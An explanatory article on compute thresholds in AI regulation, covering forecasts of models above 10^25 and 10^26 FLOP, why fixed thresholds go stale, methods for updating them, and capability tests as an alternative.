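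*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) described 10²⁶ FLOP as above the frontier. A month later, Kumar and Manning cited estimates that two public models had already passed it. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4. Newer models have probably used more, but outsiders have little data on them.

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold.

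| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast of model counts starts with a projection of how much computing power the world will use for AI. It assumes that 30–40% of that power goes into training released models, and divides this share among large and small models in the proportions of recent years. The counts include models released anywhere in the world, many of which the EU wouldn't regulate because nobody offers them there.

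Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017–2023, which included the test years, so this is weaker support than it sounds. The central growth rate they assume for computing power used for AI, 4.1-fold a year, may also be hard to sustain. It is a weighted average of the historical rate of 6.3 and a forecast of 3.4. The forecast multiplies 2.25-fold growth in the installed base of AI computing power by 1.5-fold growth in the share of it used for AI. That share can't exceed 100%, so after a few years the computing power used for AI can grow only as fast as the installed base.

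Concentration of computing power could also limit the number of models above the threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together have 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Within five years they would have about 80%, leaving far less for other developers to train such models.

Better chips and larger purchases both contribute to the ageing of compute thresholds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and reached 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, twice the threshold in the executive order that Trump had revoked two months earlier. By May 2026, the largest site on Epoch AI's list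 had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s.

Better algorithms cause a different problem by letting developers get the same abilities from less computing power. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, far below California's threshold, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁶ did at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* mentions "effective compute" as a measure that adjusts for such gains, but a regulator would have to estimate the adjustment for each training method.

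*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways developers can reach frontier abilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computing power when it answers. None of the thresholds the paper reviews covers computing power used for answering. A cluster threshold could cover it if lawmakers applied the threshold to all AI work, because the same chips can both train models and run them.

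A regulator has to decide what a compute threshold should cover before it can decide whether to raise or lower it. Larger chip stocks and faster chips are reasons to raise the threshold if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it if it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

### Ways to update the number

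The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. In October, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave 10²⁵ as the EU figure. California's technology department has to recommend any changes to the state's definition every year, starting by January 2027.

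A regulator could tie the threshold to the world's installed base. At the end of 2025, 32,500 H100e was about 0.2% of the total, so a threshold set at what 0.2% of the world's computing power could do in 90 days would have been 10²⁶. No more than about 500 owners could each hold 0.2% of the total, however much it grew. The regulator wouldn't need to know the exact total. An estimate that was too high by a factor of 1.5 would raise the threshold by the same factor, which is only about five months of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

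Annual sales would be a worse basis for a compute threshold than the installed base. If sales fell by half, a threshold tied to them would also fall by half, although developers would have more chips than the year before. But a threshold tied to the installed base would rise as that base grew, even if models of a given size remained just as dangerous. Developers would also have to plan around a number that depends on other companies' purchases.

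Kumar and Manning examine a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no clear upward trend. That would suit a regulator with a small staff. But the largest run may be secret, and one company could raise the threshold for everyone else by training an enormous model.

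A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the newest chips on sale, for example by setting it at what 32,500 of them can do in 90 days. Moving from the H100 to the B200 would raise the threshold from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶. The datasheets are public, so developers could anticipate each change. But this method ignores growth in the number of chips, which accounted for about half of the growth in leading clusters. It would also base the threshold on chips that some developers, including most in China, can't legally buy.

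The next table starts each method at 10²⁶ at the end of 2025. The assumed annual growth is 2.5-fold for the world's computing power, 1.6-fold for chip speed and fivefold for the largest training run. The fivefold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020.

| Method | Threshold after two years | Most 90-day runs the world's chips could support at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10²⁶ | 3,100 |
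| Newest chip | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,200 |
| Share of installed base | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 490 |
| Fraction of the largest run | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 120 |

The last column shows the most that the hardware would allow. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is only 47 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2027, because most chips will be used for other work and few companies will choose to train such large models. In the table, a threshold tied to the largest run would be 25 times the fixed one after two years, and a model that needed government attention in 2025 could fall far below the higher threshold.

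Capability tests avoid much of this problem because they measure what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition would cover a highly capable model that took little computing power to train. A proposal in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines results from many existing benchmarks into a simple measure of general ability, which regulators could use to identify the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies.

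However, *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a system trained on particular kinds of data might score poorly on general tests but still be dangerous in one field. The 2023 US order partly addressed this risk by setting a lower threshold for biological data. Regulators would also need far more staff to test every model than to read a number on a form.

The biggest limitation of capability tests is that they need a model to test. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so *Training Compute Thresholds* and *Beyond Training* favour using compute as a first filter, followed by closer examination. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to the main phase of training. At that point, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will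 use and for how long, and officials could check its estimate months before there is a model to test. They also recommend regularly reviewing the threshold with advice from expert groups.
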